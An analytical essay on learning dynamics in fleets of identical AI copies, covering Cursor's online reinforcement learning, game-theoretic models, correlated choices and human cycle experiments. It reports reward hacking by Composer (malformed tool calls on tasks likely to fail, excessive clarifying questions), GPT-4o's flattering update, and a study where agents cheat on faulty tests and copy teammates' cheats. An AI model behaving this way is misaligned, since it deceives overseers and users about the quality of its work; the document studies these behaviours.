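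Cursor began with Tab, a small model that suggests a programmer's next edit. The programmer accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example, in which an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer accepts with probability p, a suggestion earns on average

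0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A model that maximises this reward therefore makes a suggestion only when the suggestion has more than a 25% chance of being accepted. The actual reward also depends on other factors, including the size of the suggestion.

Cursor trained Tab with a policy gradient method, which makes high-reward responses more likely and low-reward responses less likely. The method needs data from the current version of the model, so Cursor had to deploy each version before it could calculate the next update. Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, and one round took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the benefit was fewer unwanted suggestions.

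In 2026, Cursor described a similar method for Composer, a much larger model that reads files, runs commands and edits code. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, give these steps:

1. Collect billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current checkpoint (a saved version of the weights).
2. Convert the users' reactions into rewards.
3. Calculate how to adjust all the weights, and adjust them.
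4. Run the new checkpoint on a set of tests to make sure that it has not become much worse at anything.
5. Deploy it and start again.

One round takes about five hours. Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with A/B tests, which give different versions to different users and compare the results. Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. These improvements are modest, and Jackson and colleagues do not give margins of error for them.

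### Rewards without better work

Composer also learned to earn better rewards without doing better work, which researchers call reward hacking. To read a file or run a command, the model has to write a tool call in the correct format. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls. Composer began to write invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example brought no negative reward. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and treating them as failures.

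In another case, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, since code it did not write could not lower its reward. Such questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward function gave Composer an incentive to keep asking more of them without limit. According to Jackson and colleagues, the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply without intervention. They noticed the problem in their monitoring and changed the reward.

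Both cases resemble Tab's option to show nothing, which earns zero reward. Training favors an action that earns zero whenever the alternatives earn less than zero on average. Cursor deliberately chose Tab's 25% threshold to produce this effect, but it had not intended to give Composer such an option.

### How common this is

Most developers do not seem to update deployed models this often. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain call Cursor's approach unusual and write that most other providers release a new model only every few months. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* states that the company never changes the weights behind an existing model ID and gives every updated version a new ID. Changes to the surrounding software, such as safety classifiers and the code that samples the model's output, can still slightly alter its behaviour, so its reaction rule may change even if its weights stay fixed.

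OpenAI offers both fixed and changing versions of its models. OpenAI's *chat-latest* describes snapshots that customers can use to keep a model's behaviour consistent. The name "chat-latest" refers to whichever model ChatGPT currently uses. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists replacements of that model on June 24, August 6, October 7 and November 24, 2026, six to nine weeks apart. It does not indicate whether OpenAI trained the new versions on conversations with the old ones.

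OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company trains its models partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that a new reward based on these ratings had weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. The model was learning from use, but through occasional releases rather than continuously.

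Other companies also use feedback to prepare their next model. Cognition, which develops coding agents, writes that feedback from its products directly drives its training runs. In AI Engineer's *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026), Cursor's Lee Robinson says that user comments and A/B tests help the company choose tests and training tasks for later models.

Even Cursor does most of its training in simulated coding sessions, according to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). Federico Cassano of Cursor and Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, two engineers who worked on the model, explain why in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. In a simulation, the model can attempt the same task 16 or 128 times, and the training software can compare the attempts. A real request produces only one attempt, and a bad attempt annoys a customer. Users would also abandon a poor model,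 so real-time training can improve only a model that is already good.

It is unclear whether Cursor still trains a model this way. Cassano said the method was in use when Composer 2 came out, but Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* covers only simulated tasks and other forms of feedback. By November 2026, the company's home page, *AI Coding Agent for Building Ambitious Software*, featured a different model, Grok 4.7.

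Researchers are working on similar methods. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) states that effective ways to learn directly from conversations are still lacking, and proposes training a model towards the answer it would have given if it had already seen the user's next message. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) proposes repeatedly deploying a model, collecting its experience and retraining it. In *Interactive Training* (2025), researchers used 746 recordings from 14 days of real use to continuously update an online model that simulates a computer's operating system. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) reproduces Cursor's method for Tab, but with another language model in place of the users, so it cannot show how well the method works with real users' reactions.

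### One learner in many places

Each Q-learner in a population updates its own Q-values from its own experience, whereas all copies of Composer have the same weights. Cursor pools the reactions to all the copies, calculates one update and sends it to every copy. Dzhulgakov says that the system for sending new weights reproduces them bit for bit.

If a user rejects an edit, the copy that made it keeps the same weights for the rest of the session. Some hours later, an update may make every copy slightly less likely to make such an edit, including copies whose users liked similar edits.

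A single learner also cannot divide up the work as a population can. Copies with the same weights need some difference in their contexts for some to always use search service A and the rest to always use B. Without that difference, they all have to choose at random with the same odds.

The fleet is not always uniform. During an A/B test, different users get different checkpoints, and users can switch to another company's model at any time. But the checkpoints in a test come from the same training process, so they are not independent learners.

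### What the replicator equation would get right

Cursor's accounts do not discuss population dynamics, so applying the replicator equation to this kind of learner is an inference. Two of the problems that made the equation fail for Q-learners should largely disappear, because copies with the same weights cannot start with different Q-values, and pooling their data gives the learner plenty of data even on rare actions. An action that Tab chose in 1% of its requests would occur about 4 million times a day. However, Jackson and colleagues warn that users' reactions are a noisy signal and that training needs large batches to make progress.

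However, Cursor used a policy gradient method for Tab, which is not Q-learning and leads to a different equation. Suppose, as a great simplification, that the shared policy has just one score z_i for each action, and that the softmax rule with T = 1 turns the scores into probabilities x_i. When a copy takes action i and receives a reward r, the basic method makes two changes:

z_i becomes z_i + ηr(1 − x_i)

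z_k becomes z_k − ηr x_k, for every other action k

Here η is the step size. Averaged over a large batch, the change in each score is

η x_i (r_i − r̄)

where r_i is the average reward of action i and r̄ is the average over all actions. This is the right-hand side of the replicator equation, but it gives the change in a score instead of a probability. For two actions and small steps, the probability of A then changes at the rate

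dx/dt = 2η x²(1 − x)² (r_A − r_B)

The replicator equation has x(1 − x) where the shared learner's equation has 2x²(1 − x)². Both equations give the same direction of change for the fleet and the same rest points. With η = 1, the shared learner moves half as fast as the replicator equation predicts when x is 50%, and 2% as fast when x is 1%. With three or more actions, the path can also differ. In a real model the scores depend on billions of shared weights, so an update based on one situation can also change behaviour in others.

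In this simplified model, a single learner settles at the Nash equilibrium, as a population of self-interested agents would, rather than at the best arrangement for the whole fleet. The method credits each action only with the reward that followed it and does not count the delay that the action caused for other copies. For the search services, the Nash equilibrium has 62.5% of copies on A and an average search time of 3.5 seconds, while the best arrangement has 56.25% on A and an average of 3.47 seconds.

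### Overshooting between checkpoints

A fleet that learns this way changes its policy only when a new checkpoint arrives. If L is the logarithm of the odds of choosing A, one update in the search example gives

L' = L + 2η x(1 − x)(5 − 8x)

The slope at the equilibrium is 1 − 16η[b(1 − b)]², with b = 0.625. When η exceeds about 2.28, the slope falls below −1 and the fleet overshoots, as fast learners do under multiplicative weights. With η = 2.5, the share on A eventually alternates between about 54% and 73%. If a new checkpoint arrived every five hours, a full cycle would take ten hours.

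An A/B test might not prevent this. Suppose 73% of copies use service A, which makes it slower than B. A new checkpoint that chooses A only 54% of the time goes to a few users for testing. The test group is too small to change the delays, so its searches are faster and the new checkpoint looks better. Once every copy runs it, B becomes the slower service. Testing a copy on its own would not reveal the problem either.

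Cursor has not published figures that would place Composer on this scale. Cassano says real-time training has to take "very large steps", but he may mean the amount of data in each update rather than the change in the model's behaviour. The technical report describes small weight updates in Composer 2's simulated training and a penalty on large changes in the model's probabilities. Cassano also expects the time between checkpoints to grow as Composer takes on longer tasks, because users will take longer to react.

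### Approval and payoffs

The search example assumes that copies affect one another's rewards, which may rarely be true of Composer. Its reward comes from its user's reactions, and most copies presumably work on unrelated code. If users prefer one way of responding no matter how common it is, training should simply make it more common. The instability above occurs only if a behaviour's reward falls as it spreads, which could happen if copies slowed down a shared server or edited the same files.

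Rewards could also change because people adapt. Users might welcome an occasional clarifying question but tire of them once every response contains one. Developers can also change the reward function, as Cursor did when Composer asked too many questions. If they overcorrected, the model might start editing too eagerly, and they would have to change the reward again. This cycle would depend on the developers' decisions as well as the model's learning, so an equation for the model alone could not predict it.

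### What a cycle would look like

In a cycle across checkpoints, a behaviour such as including an edit in a response would repeatedly become more and then less common. One reversal would not be enough to show a cycle. GPT-4o became more flattering and then less so, but only because OpenAI withdrew the update.

Composer's behaviour could vary in a daily cycle even if its weights never changed. A new checkpoint appears every five hours, so programmers in different countries may use different checkpoints and make different requests. Testing every saved checkpoint on the same prompts would remove this effect. If the cycle came from the model overshooting, it should persist on those prompts, and smaller updates should end it.

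A cycle could be invisible in an overall score. In the earlier rock-paper-scissors population, the average payoff is always zero, however much the shares of the three moves change. To detect a cycle, researchers would therefore need the frequencies of particular behaviours at each checkpoint. Jackson and colleagues published charts of Composer's training score across checkpoints and its edit rate over time. They describe the risk of a steady fall in edits, which they prevented, but report no cycling.

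## The view that correlation and social influence govern copies

On this view, correlation and social influence largely determine what the copies do, and differences in payoff matter less. Random variation in individual choices averages out in a large population only if the copies choose independently, apart from any dependence the replicator-dynamics equation already includes. Copies of one model have the same weights and often read the same news, results and instructions, so many of them may favor the same option at the same time. They may also read one another's messages and follow them whether or not doing so improves their payoff.

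### Why adding copies may not help

Suppose each of N copies chooses search service A with probability p. The pairwise correlation ρ measures how much more often two copies make the same choice than independent copies would. It is 0 for independent copies and 1 for copies that always choose alike.

If a choice counts as 1 for A and 0 for B, it has variance p(1 − p), and any two choices have covariance ρp(1 − p). The share on A is the sum of all N choices divided by N. Adding up the N variances and N(N − 1) covariances and dividing by N² gives

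variance of the share = p(1 − p)[1/N + (1 − 1/N)ρ]

As the fleet grows, the 1/N term approaches zero and the other term approaches ρ. With 10,000 copies and p = 0.5, the standard deviation of the share (its typical distance from the average) is 0.5 percentage points if ρ = 0. If ρ = 0.1, it is about 16 points, the same as for ten independent copies. The table gives the standard deviation in percentage points for other fleet sizes.

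| ρ | 100 copies | 10,000 copies | 1,000,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 7.1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.1 | 16.5 | 15.8 | 15.8 |

In the search example, independent copies that each choose A with probability 0.625 wait 3.5 seconds on average. If their choices are correlated with ρ = 0.1, the average wait rises to about 3.69 seconds, because a copy tends to choose a service when many others do. Copies that choose A wait 3.65 seconds on average, and copies that choose B wait 3.75. The two waits would be equal if about 64% of copies chose A instead of 62.5%. So a correlation of 0.1 barely moves the equilibrium, but it makes the share of copies choosing A vary widely around that equilibrium.

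### Correlation that an equation can include

Some correlation is harmless to a mean-field model. Suppose all copies read a signal s and then choose A independently, each with probability π(s). Their correlation is

ρ = variance of π(s) / [p(1 − p)]

For example, the correlation is 0.1 if half the time the signal gives every copy a 66% chance of choosing A, and the other half it gives every copy a 34% chance.

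If the signal is the last round's delays, a frozen copy's reaction rule already includes it. In the earlier fleet that swings between 7% and 93% on A, the correlation between two copies' choices over many rounds is about 0.74. The equation still predicts the share in each round almost exactly, because the copies choose independently once they have read the delays.

The signal could also be something the equation omits, such as a news story or a change to every copy's prompt. The whole fleet would then shift together, but the equation would model the shift as independent chance in each copy, which averages out. Researchers could add a random term that affects all copies at once, but the equation would then predict a range of possible paths instead of a single one.

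*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* makes the related point that agents that all randomise with the same probability are safe as long as they do so independently. The danger arises when agents reason deterministically in similar ways about the same recent history, because their choices become correlated and demand varies more.

### A crowded minority

Correlation is costly in the minority game, where the crowded side loses. In the games that mixed Gemini Pro with the weaker Gemini Flash-Lite, Chong and colleagues used ε for how far Flash-Lite copies lean towards one side and q for the probability that a Pro copy picks the other. Their formula for the surplus of votes, D(f), is zero when the share of Pro copies is

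f* = 2ε / (2ε + 2q − 1)

With the earlier estimates of ε = 0.039 and q = 0.737, this is 14%.

Chong and colleagues compare two predictions for what happens when Pro copies make up a larger share, f, of the population. Under herding, every Pro copy keeps following the same rule, so together they become the majority and lose. Under sharing, Pro copies split between the sides well enough to keep an advantage, which would be 2ε/f in a very large population. The table shows how many more points per round a Pro copy earned than a Flash-Lite copy in groups of eleven.

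| Pro copies | Herding | Sharing | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.11 |
| 2 | +0.02 | +0.23 | −0.02 |
| 3 | −0.06 | +0.21 | −0.04 |
| 6 | −0.30 | +0.36 | −0.33 |

The measurements are much closer to herding, and the advantage had clearly reversed by a share of 0.55. In the mixed groups, the correlation between Pro copies was 0.22 to 0.25, and the correlation between Flash-Lite copies was close to zero. If Pro copies respond to the same record of winning sides and otherwise choose independently, their correlation should be (2q − 1)², or 0.22. The correlation therefore seems to come mostly from that record, which every copy could see, and an equation containing the Pro copies' rule could include it.

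The correlation between copies was still harmful. In a group of eleven Pro copies, it was 0.16, and each copy lost 0.40 points per round, compared with about 0.25 for players who choose by coin toss. If the same correlation held among 10,000 copies, the share choosing one side would have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, but nobody has tested this.

Chong and colleagues then put a private random number in each copy's prompt, which the copy could use as a coin toss or ignore. The correlation between Pro copies fell from 0.24 to 0.01 with two copies and from 0.25 to 0.09 with six, but hardly changed with three. Adding the number did not restore the Pro copies' advantage, and a lone Pro copy lost the small advantage it had. One reason may be that few choices followed the number.

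Pro copies also have to randomise more often as they become more common. With the estimated ε and q, Pro copies that make up 55% of a very large population would have to replace about 86% of their choices with coin tosses to stay in the minority. The pilot used only one pair of models and one prompt, and the result for six Pro copies with random numbers comes from a single run.

### Copies that have to differ

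Players in a minority game can use past rounds to work out who should go where. Without that history, copies find it harder to choose differently. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked 16 models and 301 people to name things such as a city, a colour or a letter. Depending on the version, the task was to give any valid answer, match a partner's answer, or differ from it. Each model's partner was a copy of itself. The table shows how often two partners gave the same answer.

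| Task | People | Copies of one model |
|---|---|---|
| Any valid answer | 14% | 58% |
| Same answer as partner | 31% | 72% |
| Different answer from partner | 4% | 27% |

The copies responded to what the task rewarded. When models had to name a number, for example, 6% of them chose 1 if any answer would do, and 79% did if they had to match. But they were much worse than people at giving different answers. When they had to differ, two copies of DeepSeek-R1 agreed 11% of the time, and two copies of Gemma 3 27B agreed 93% of the time. Telling them that their partner was an identical copy had little effect. Raising the sampling temperature or giving the copies different personas reduced agreement, but even at extreme temperatures the copies were worse than people at differing.

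These agreement rates do not measure ρ. Ballestero and colleagues collected each answer separately, and independent copies often agree if they share a favourite. Two copies that each choose service A with probability 0.9 agree 82% of the time, although ρ is zero. A fleet of such copies would be steady and easy to predict, with 90% on A, but badly divided between the services. A shared favourite leads to correlation only if something changes it for all copies at once, such as a new prompt.

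Stronger models may be better at choosing different actions from their copies when a game requires it. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told 13 models that the other players were running the same model, and had them play single rounds without communication. On their scale, 0 is the result at a Nash equilibrium, 1 is the best joint result and −1 is the worst. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna scored above 0 in almost all two-player games. Several small open models did well when matching actions was rewarded, but scored below −0.5 when the players had to choose different actions.

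Larger groups were harder for the models. In a congestion game for two teams with two actions, two of the open models scored about 0.5, but most scored below 0. With three actions, hardly any stayed above 0. Sinishaw and colleagues did not test the two stronger models in teams because of the cost.

### Overcrowded bars

*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* reports 43 runs of the El Farol problem with three or four agents each. Larger models overcrowded the bar in 72.5% of rounds and smaller ones in 53.8%. If three agents with room for one each went independently with probability 1/3, the bar would be overcrowded in 26% of rounds. If four agents with room for two each went independently with probability 1/2, it would be overcrowded in 31%.

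But this baseline is meant to prevent overcrowding, whereas the agents' instructions were to maximise their own payoff. An agent earned a point by going when there was room or by staying home when the bar was overcrowded, and otherwise lost one. Independent players who all follow the same mixed Nash equilibrium would overcrowd the bar in 50% of rounds with three players and 57% with four. The smaller models did about as well as selfish but independent players would. The larger models did worse, perhaps because their choices were correlated or because they went too often. The runs also differed in their prompts and in how much the agents explored, so model size may not explain the difference.

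Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, found no large swings in bar attendance among 20 copies of GPT-4o. The copies moved around a grid with a bar in the middle, and the bar became uncomfortable when 60% of them were inside. They had no assigned goal, kept short memories and could send messages to others nearby. In all ten runs, attendance rose and then settled slightly above 60%. Because the copies had different positions and memories and could move only one square at a time, they could not all enter or leave at once.

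Crowding affected the copies' choices. Those inside the bar chose to stay where they were 76.5% of the time when it was comfortable and 42.4% of the time when it was crowded. But they also behaved socially. They gathered in groups before going in, and those that had been inside longer were more likely to remain when it became crowded.

### Traders who read the same news

Agents in a market also affect one another's results, and the variance formula applies to them if the amount each agent trades replaces the choice between A and B. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) replace p(1 − p) with σ², the variance of one agent's trades after removing its response to the gap between the price and the asset's true value. They use the term "floor" for ρσ², the part that remains however large N is.

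Ross and colleagues measured the correlation by giving seven models 64 trading scenarios. The variance floor was about half of a single model's variance, which implies an average correlation of about 0.5. More capable models were more strongly correlated with one another, but sharing a developer made no clear difference.

This figure may be too high for individual copies. Ross and colleagues averaged five answers from each model before comparing models, which removes much of the random variation between single answers. They also controlled only for the price gap, although the scenarios varied in other ways, including analysts' views. If all models react to an analyst's view in the same way, an equation that includes that view could predict their reaction.

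Ross and colleagues then simulated a market with copies of one model and traders who bought and sold at random. The price followed the asset's true value more closely when a larger share of the traders were copies. All the copies could see an estimate of this value, so acting alike was useful.

It became harmful when every copy also read eight comments per round claiming that the estimate was 25% to 30% too high. In a market of only copies, the average pricing error was then five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. 42% of the orders from Claude Sonnet 4.6 moved the price in the right direction, compared with 100% when the comments were neutral. The comments also told the copies to trade on the lower estimate, so this experiment partly tests whether copies follow instructions in what they read.

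Mixing models would remove only part of the correlated variance. Ross and colleagues divide that variance into a component shared within a model family and a component shared by all traders. An equal mixture of two unrelated families would halve the first component and leave the second unchanged. In their market, the second arose mainly because all traders started with the same cash and holdings and so reached their limits at about the same time.

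### Opinions without payoffs

Copies that read one another's messages can influence each other even when none of them receives a reward. El, Paeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, studied about 10,000 communities, most of them with 32 agents. All agents in a community usually ran the same model but had different personas or mathematical expertise. The agents chose between two answers to a mathematics problem or a political statement, and exchanged messages for eight rounds. The prompt described each sender as someone the agent tended to agree with (a friendly tie) or disagree with (an unfriendly tie).

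El and colleagues described the agents with a version of the Ising model, which physicists use for magnets. In that model, each atom points up or down and tends to line up with its neighbours, while heat disturbs the alignment. Here an agent's answer s is +1 or −1, and agent i answers +1 in the next round with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−h_i)), where h_i = β Σ_j J_ij s_j + g_i

J_ij is 1 for a friendly tie, −1 for an unfriendly tie and 0 for no tie. β is the strength of social influence, and g_i is the agent's own leaning on the question. The formula contains no payoffs. The version that worked best uses separate strengths for friendly and unfriendly ties.

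El and colleagues scored predictions so that always predicting the same answer, or always predicting no change, would be right 50% of the time. On questions not used to fit the model, it predicted the next answer correctly 75% to 86% of the time. Given only the initial opinions, it was right 61% to 77% of the time over the eight rounds. A simpler model in which agents respond to the group's average opinion predicted only 54% to 74% of next answers correctly, so it matters who talks to whom. On three kinds of network not used for fitting, the fitted model correctly predicted 85% to 98% of the next answers of GPT-4o mini agents.

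Repeated runs with the same agents, ties and question often ended differently, so no model could predict every community's final state. In general, weak opinions became stronger and communities moved toward consensus. Friendly ties had more influence than unfriendly ones. On mathematics problems, agents with the right answer influenced others more, so agents were not blindly imitating each other.

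*Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses an even simpler setting, in which agents on a grid see only their neighbours' yes or no and reply with their own preferred state. It separates the agents' built-in bias from their tendency to follow neighbours. This matters because agents that would all have said yes anyway may agree without influencing one another.

### How influence and payoffs interact

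The Ising model and the Q-learning dynamics can lead to the same outcomes. Suppose all agents have friendly ties with one another and no leaning of their own. Let m be the share answering +1 minus the share answering −1, and let B be the total influence of all the ties on one agent. In the mean-field version, the group is at rest when

m = tanh(Bm/2)

For Q-learners in the earlier coordination game, where the reward for using a note format is the share of agents using it, the condition is m = tanh(m/2T). The two conditions are identical if B = 1/T. This comparison follows from the formulas, though El and colleagues do not make it. A population that settles on one format could therefore consist of agents that imitate one another or agents that have learned that matching is rewarded.

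In a congestion game, payoffs push copies away from the crowded service, while social influence pushes them toward it. Moderate influence could therefore steady the fleet that swings between 7% and 93% on service A, but strong influence would keep most copies on one crowded service. Let m be the share on A minus the share on B in the last round. Without messages from other copies, each copy's log-odds of choosing A are −3m. If messages add 2m, the total is −m and the swing dies out. If they add 6m, the total is +3m and the fleet settles with about 93% of copies on one service, even though that service is much slower.

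### Updating at the same time

El and colleagues warn that synchronous updating can itself create oscillations. For example, two agents may want to agree but start with opposite opinions. If both change at once, they swap opinions and still disagree, and this can continue forever. If one changes first, they agree immediately.

They therefore also tested GPT-4o mini agents that reconsidered at random times, about once every two rounds on average. In a continuous-time version of the model, only a fraction e of the agents reconsider in a given round, and the others keep their opinion. This version predicted the tested agents' opinions better than every simpler alternative.

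If only a fraction e of the copies reconsider in each round, the slope at the rest point of the same swinging fleet, without messages, changes from −1.5 to 1 − 2.5e. The swing then dies out if e is below 80%. An experiment in which all copies move together may therefore show a cycle that would not occur in a deployed fleet, where users start tasks at different times. A fleet that acts on a fixed schedule, such as hourly, would be more like the experiment.

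### Agreeing on a word

The naming game combines social influence with repeated rewards. In *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations*, Saab and Abdallah (2026) had ten agents with fixed weights choose among ten nonsense words for 200 rounds. Agents met in pairs and earned a reward when they chose the same word. Each agent's prompt included its last reward and its total so far, and in some versions a record of the last three or ten meetings.

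All 90 populations with these records agreed on a word at least temporarily, while none of the 45 without them ended in agreement. In further tests, Saab and Abdallah removed only the partners' words from the records, and no population reached agreement. This suggests that the agents relied mainly on their partners' choices. Rewards guided them less, partly because two agents choosing among ten words rarely match at first.

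Populations of Qwen2.5-14B repeatedly reached agreement and then lost it. Only 6 of 18 ended in agreement, compared with all 18 for the larger Qwen2.5-32B. The 14B model gave too much weight to the latest meeting. When two records favoured one word and the most recent favoured another, it preferred the recent word in 92% of tests, compared with 25% for the 32B model. A single disagreement could therefore disturb a settled population, although this does not fully explain why the 14B populations remained unsettled.

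Which agents met also mattered. When Saab and Abdallah paired agents with similar preferences, a mixture of four models never reached agreement in 27 runs, even though every agent had a partner in every round. Some mixtures remained divided even when different models met often. In one of them, Yi agents adopted a word from another model in at most 3% of their opportunities to do so. An equation that contains only the share of agents using each word would miss these differences.

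### Copying a cheat

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied how social influence affects cheating that an agent's instructions forbid. Agents with fixed weights solved programming problems that included a faulty test, which correct code failed. An agent could report the fault or cheat by writing code that passed the faulty test. Copies of GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams, 4% cheated when the shared record contained only honest work, and 94% did when it contained a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

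Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 copies, in which each copy saw the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents were always honest. The share of the other copies that cheated rose from 11% in the round after the first cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among copies with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the honest agents posted warnings, only 12% of copies were cheating after three rounds.

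These results do not separate social influence from payoffs. A mark of acceptance shows an agent what succeeds, so copying a cheat marked as accepted resembles payoff-biased imitation. When Vaid added a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. However, most agents also copied a cheat marked as rejected, and cheating spread through the networks although nothing there was marked as accepted. Agents may also have copied because the cheat showed them how to pass a test that honest code could not pass.

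The influence depended on the context and the model. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 copies followed the rule. In a separate experiment, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. The 70% rate fell to 39% when a fresh copy took over with only written notes. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

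### The case for payoffs

Several of these studies also show that copies respond to rewards. The copies tested by Ballestero and colleagues changed their answers when they were rewarded for differing instead of matching, and the simulated traders corrected prices when the comments were neutral. In many of the other experiments, payoffs had little chance to affect behavior. The games of Sinishaw and colleagues lasted one round, so the copies had no earlier payoffs to learn from, and the communities of El and colleagues had no payoffs.

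Most groups were also small. Vaid's networks had 256 copies, but each copy saw only six others, and most of the other groups had 3 to 64 agents. Baumann and Starnini cite experiments in which language models follow a majority less strongly as the group grows, so social influence may be weaker in a large fleet than in these small groups.

Many of the models were old or small, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B, and it is unclear how newer ones would differ. Ross and colleagues found stronger correlation among more capable models, but in the study by Sinishaw and colleagues, the strongest models were best at choosing different actions.

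None of these studies fitted the replicator equation or the Q-learning dynamics to its data as a rival explanation. El and colleagues compared their model with alternatives that assume no change, no interaction or a response to the average opinion. None of these alternatives includes learning from payoffs.

In the naming game, the two explanations predict the same result, because agents earn rewards by following others. Their predictions differ more clearly when agents have to spread out, as in a congestion game. But the experiments here that repeatedly rewarded agents for spreading out, the minority game and the El Farol study with three or four agents, had at most eleven players.

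## How to detect cycles and chaos in a fleet and find their cause

If the share of copies on service A keeps rising and falling, any of the four views might explain why. Researchers who studied human players had a similar problem, because they had to show that a group was cycling and then find a rule that explained the cycle.

### Cycles among people

In *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game* (Cason, Friedman and Hopkins, 2013), groups of eight people played variants of rock-paper-scissors for three minutes at a time. Each player played against the whole group, and a coloured map showed what every choice would earn at that moment. The equilibrium was 25% rock, 25% paper and 50% scissors. In theory, cycles die out in the stable variant and persist in the unstable ones.

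When players could change their choices only gradually, groups in both kinds of game circled the equilibrium eight or nine times in three minutes. They circled in the opposite direction when the researchers reversed which actions beat which. In the stable game, the cycles shrank but did not disappear, and the groups stayed about 10 percentage points from equilibrium.

*Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (Wang, Xu and Zhou, 2014) studied 60 groups of six students. In each of 300 rounds, a computer paired the players at random, and each player saw only the result of their own match. The groups rotated from rock to paper to scissors at an average of 0.018 to 0.031 turns per round, depending on the payoff for winning, or about five to nine turns per session. *Cycle frequency in standard Rock-Paper-Scissors games* (Xu, Zhou and Wang, 2013) reported an average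 of 0.029 turns per round in an earlier experiment with 12 groups. The records were noisy, and 11 of the 59 groups analysed in the 2014 experiment rotated backwards overall, so a single group could easily have shown the wrong direction.

### Counting rotations

We can measure rotation by placing rock, paper and scissors at the corners of a triangle, with the even split at its centre. Each population state then lies at some angle around the centre, with rock at 0°, paper at 120° and scissors at 240°. The population here is 12 copies.

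| Round | Rock, paper, scissors | Direction | Turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6, 3, 3 | 0° | |
| 2 | 5, 5, 2 | 60° | +60° |
| 3 | 3, 6, 3 | 120° | +60° |
| 4 | 2, 5, 5 | 180° | +60° |
| 5 | 3, 6, 3 | 120° | −60° |
| 6 | 3, 3, 6 | 240° | +120° |
| 7 | 5, 2, 5 | 300° | +60° |
| 8 | 6, 3, 3 | 0° | +60° |

The turns add up to 360°, so the population made one rotation in seven steps, or 0.14 rotations per round. Random movement would produce about as many backward turns as forward ones, so the total would stay near zero.

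Cason and colleagues instead drew a line from the equilibrium to the edge of the triangle and counted crossings. Their index is the number of forward crossings minus backward crossings, divided by the total. If the line runs between the states of rounds 3 and 4, the population above crosses it twice forwards and once backwards, so the index is 0.33. If it runs between the states of rounds 1 and 2, the population crosses it once, forwards, and the index is 1. In a short record, the index can therefore depend on where the line is drawn.

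With gradual changes, the index was 0.86 in the stable game and 1.00 in the unstable one. When all players moved simultaneously, Cason and colleagues found no clear cycles in the stable game. *A Comment on "Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game"* (2013) corrected two mistakes in their counting method, tried lines across the whole triangle, and found significant cycles in that game as well.

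With only two search services, one service's share determines the other's, so a swing appears as a negative correlation between one round's share and the next rather than as a rotation. The overall share can also hide cycles completely. If half the copies alternate A, B, A, B and the other half alternate B, A, B, A, the share on A is always 50%.

In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) tracked individual copies of four small open models as they played ten-round games in pairs. Copies of Qwen 2.5 7B changed action 94% of the time when they could not exchange messages. A player who chose A with a fixed probability p, independently each round, would change action with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half. The copies alternated even in a game where one action always gave a higher payoff, so learning from payoffs is a poor explanation.

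### Which rules fitted

The replicator equation did not fit the human cycles well. In the unstable games, it predicts swings that grow until nearly everyone plays the same action in turn, but the swings that Cason and colleagues observed stayed much smaller. A better fit was perturbed best response:

dx/dt = a[ψ(x) − x]

Here ψ(x) is the mixture players would choose in a noisy response to the current state x, and a is the speed of adjustment. A cycle that fits this equation is not evidence of learning, because frozen copies would follow the same kind of equation if a fraction of them reconsidered each round and applied a fixed reaction rule to the latest state.

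Wang, Xu and Zhou also explained their cycles with a fixed rule, in which a player's next move depends only on whether the last one won, tied or lost. Winners tended to repeat their move. Except when the payoff for winning was lowest, losers tended to switch to the move their previous move would have beaten. With probabilities estimated from the players' choices, the rule predicted 0.017 to 0.035 turns per round, close to the measured values. A model in which players ignored their results predicted almost no rotation.

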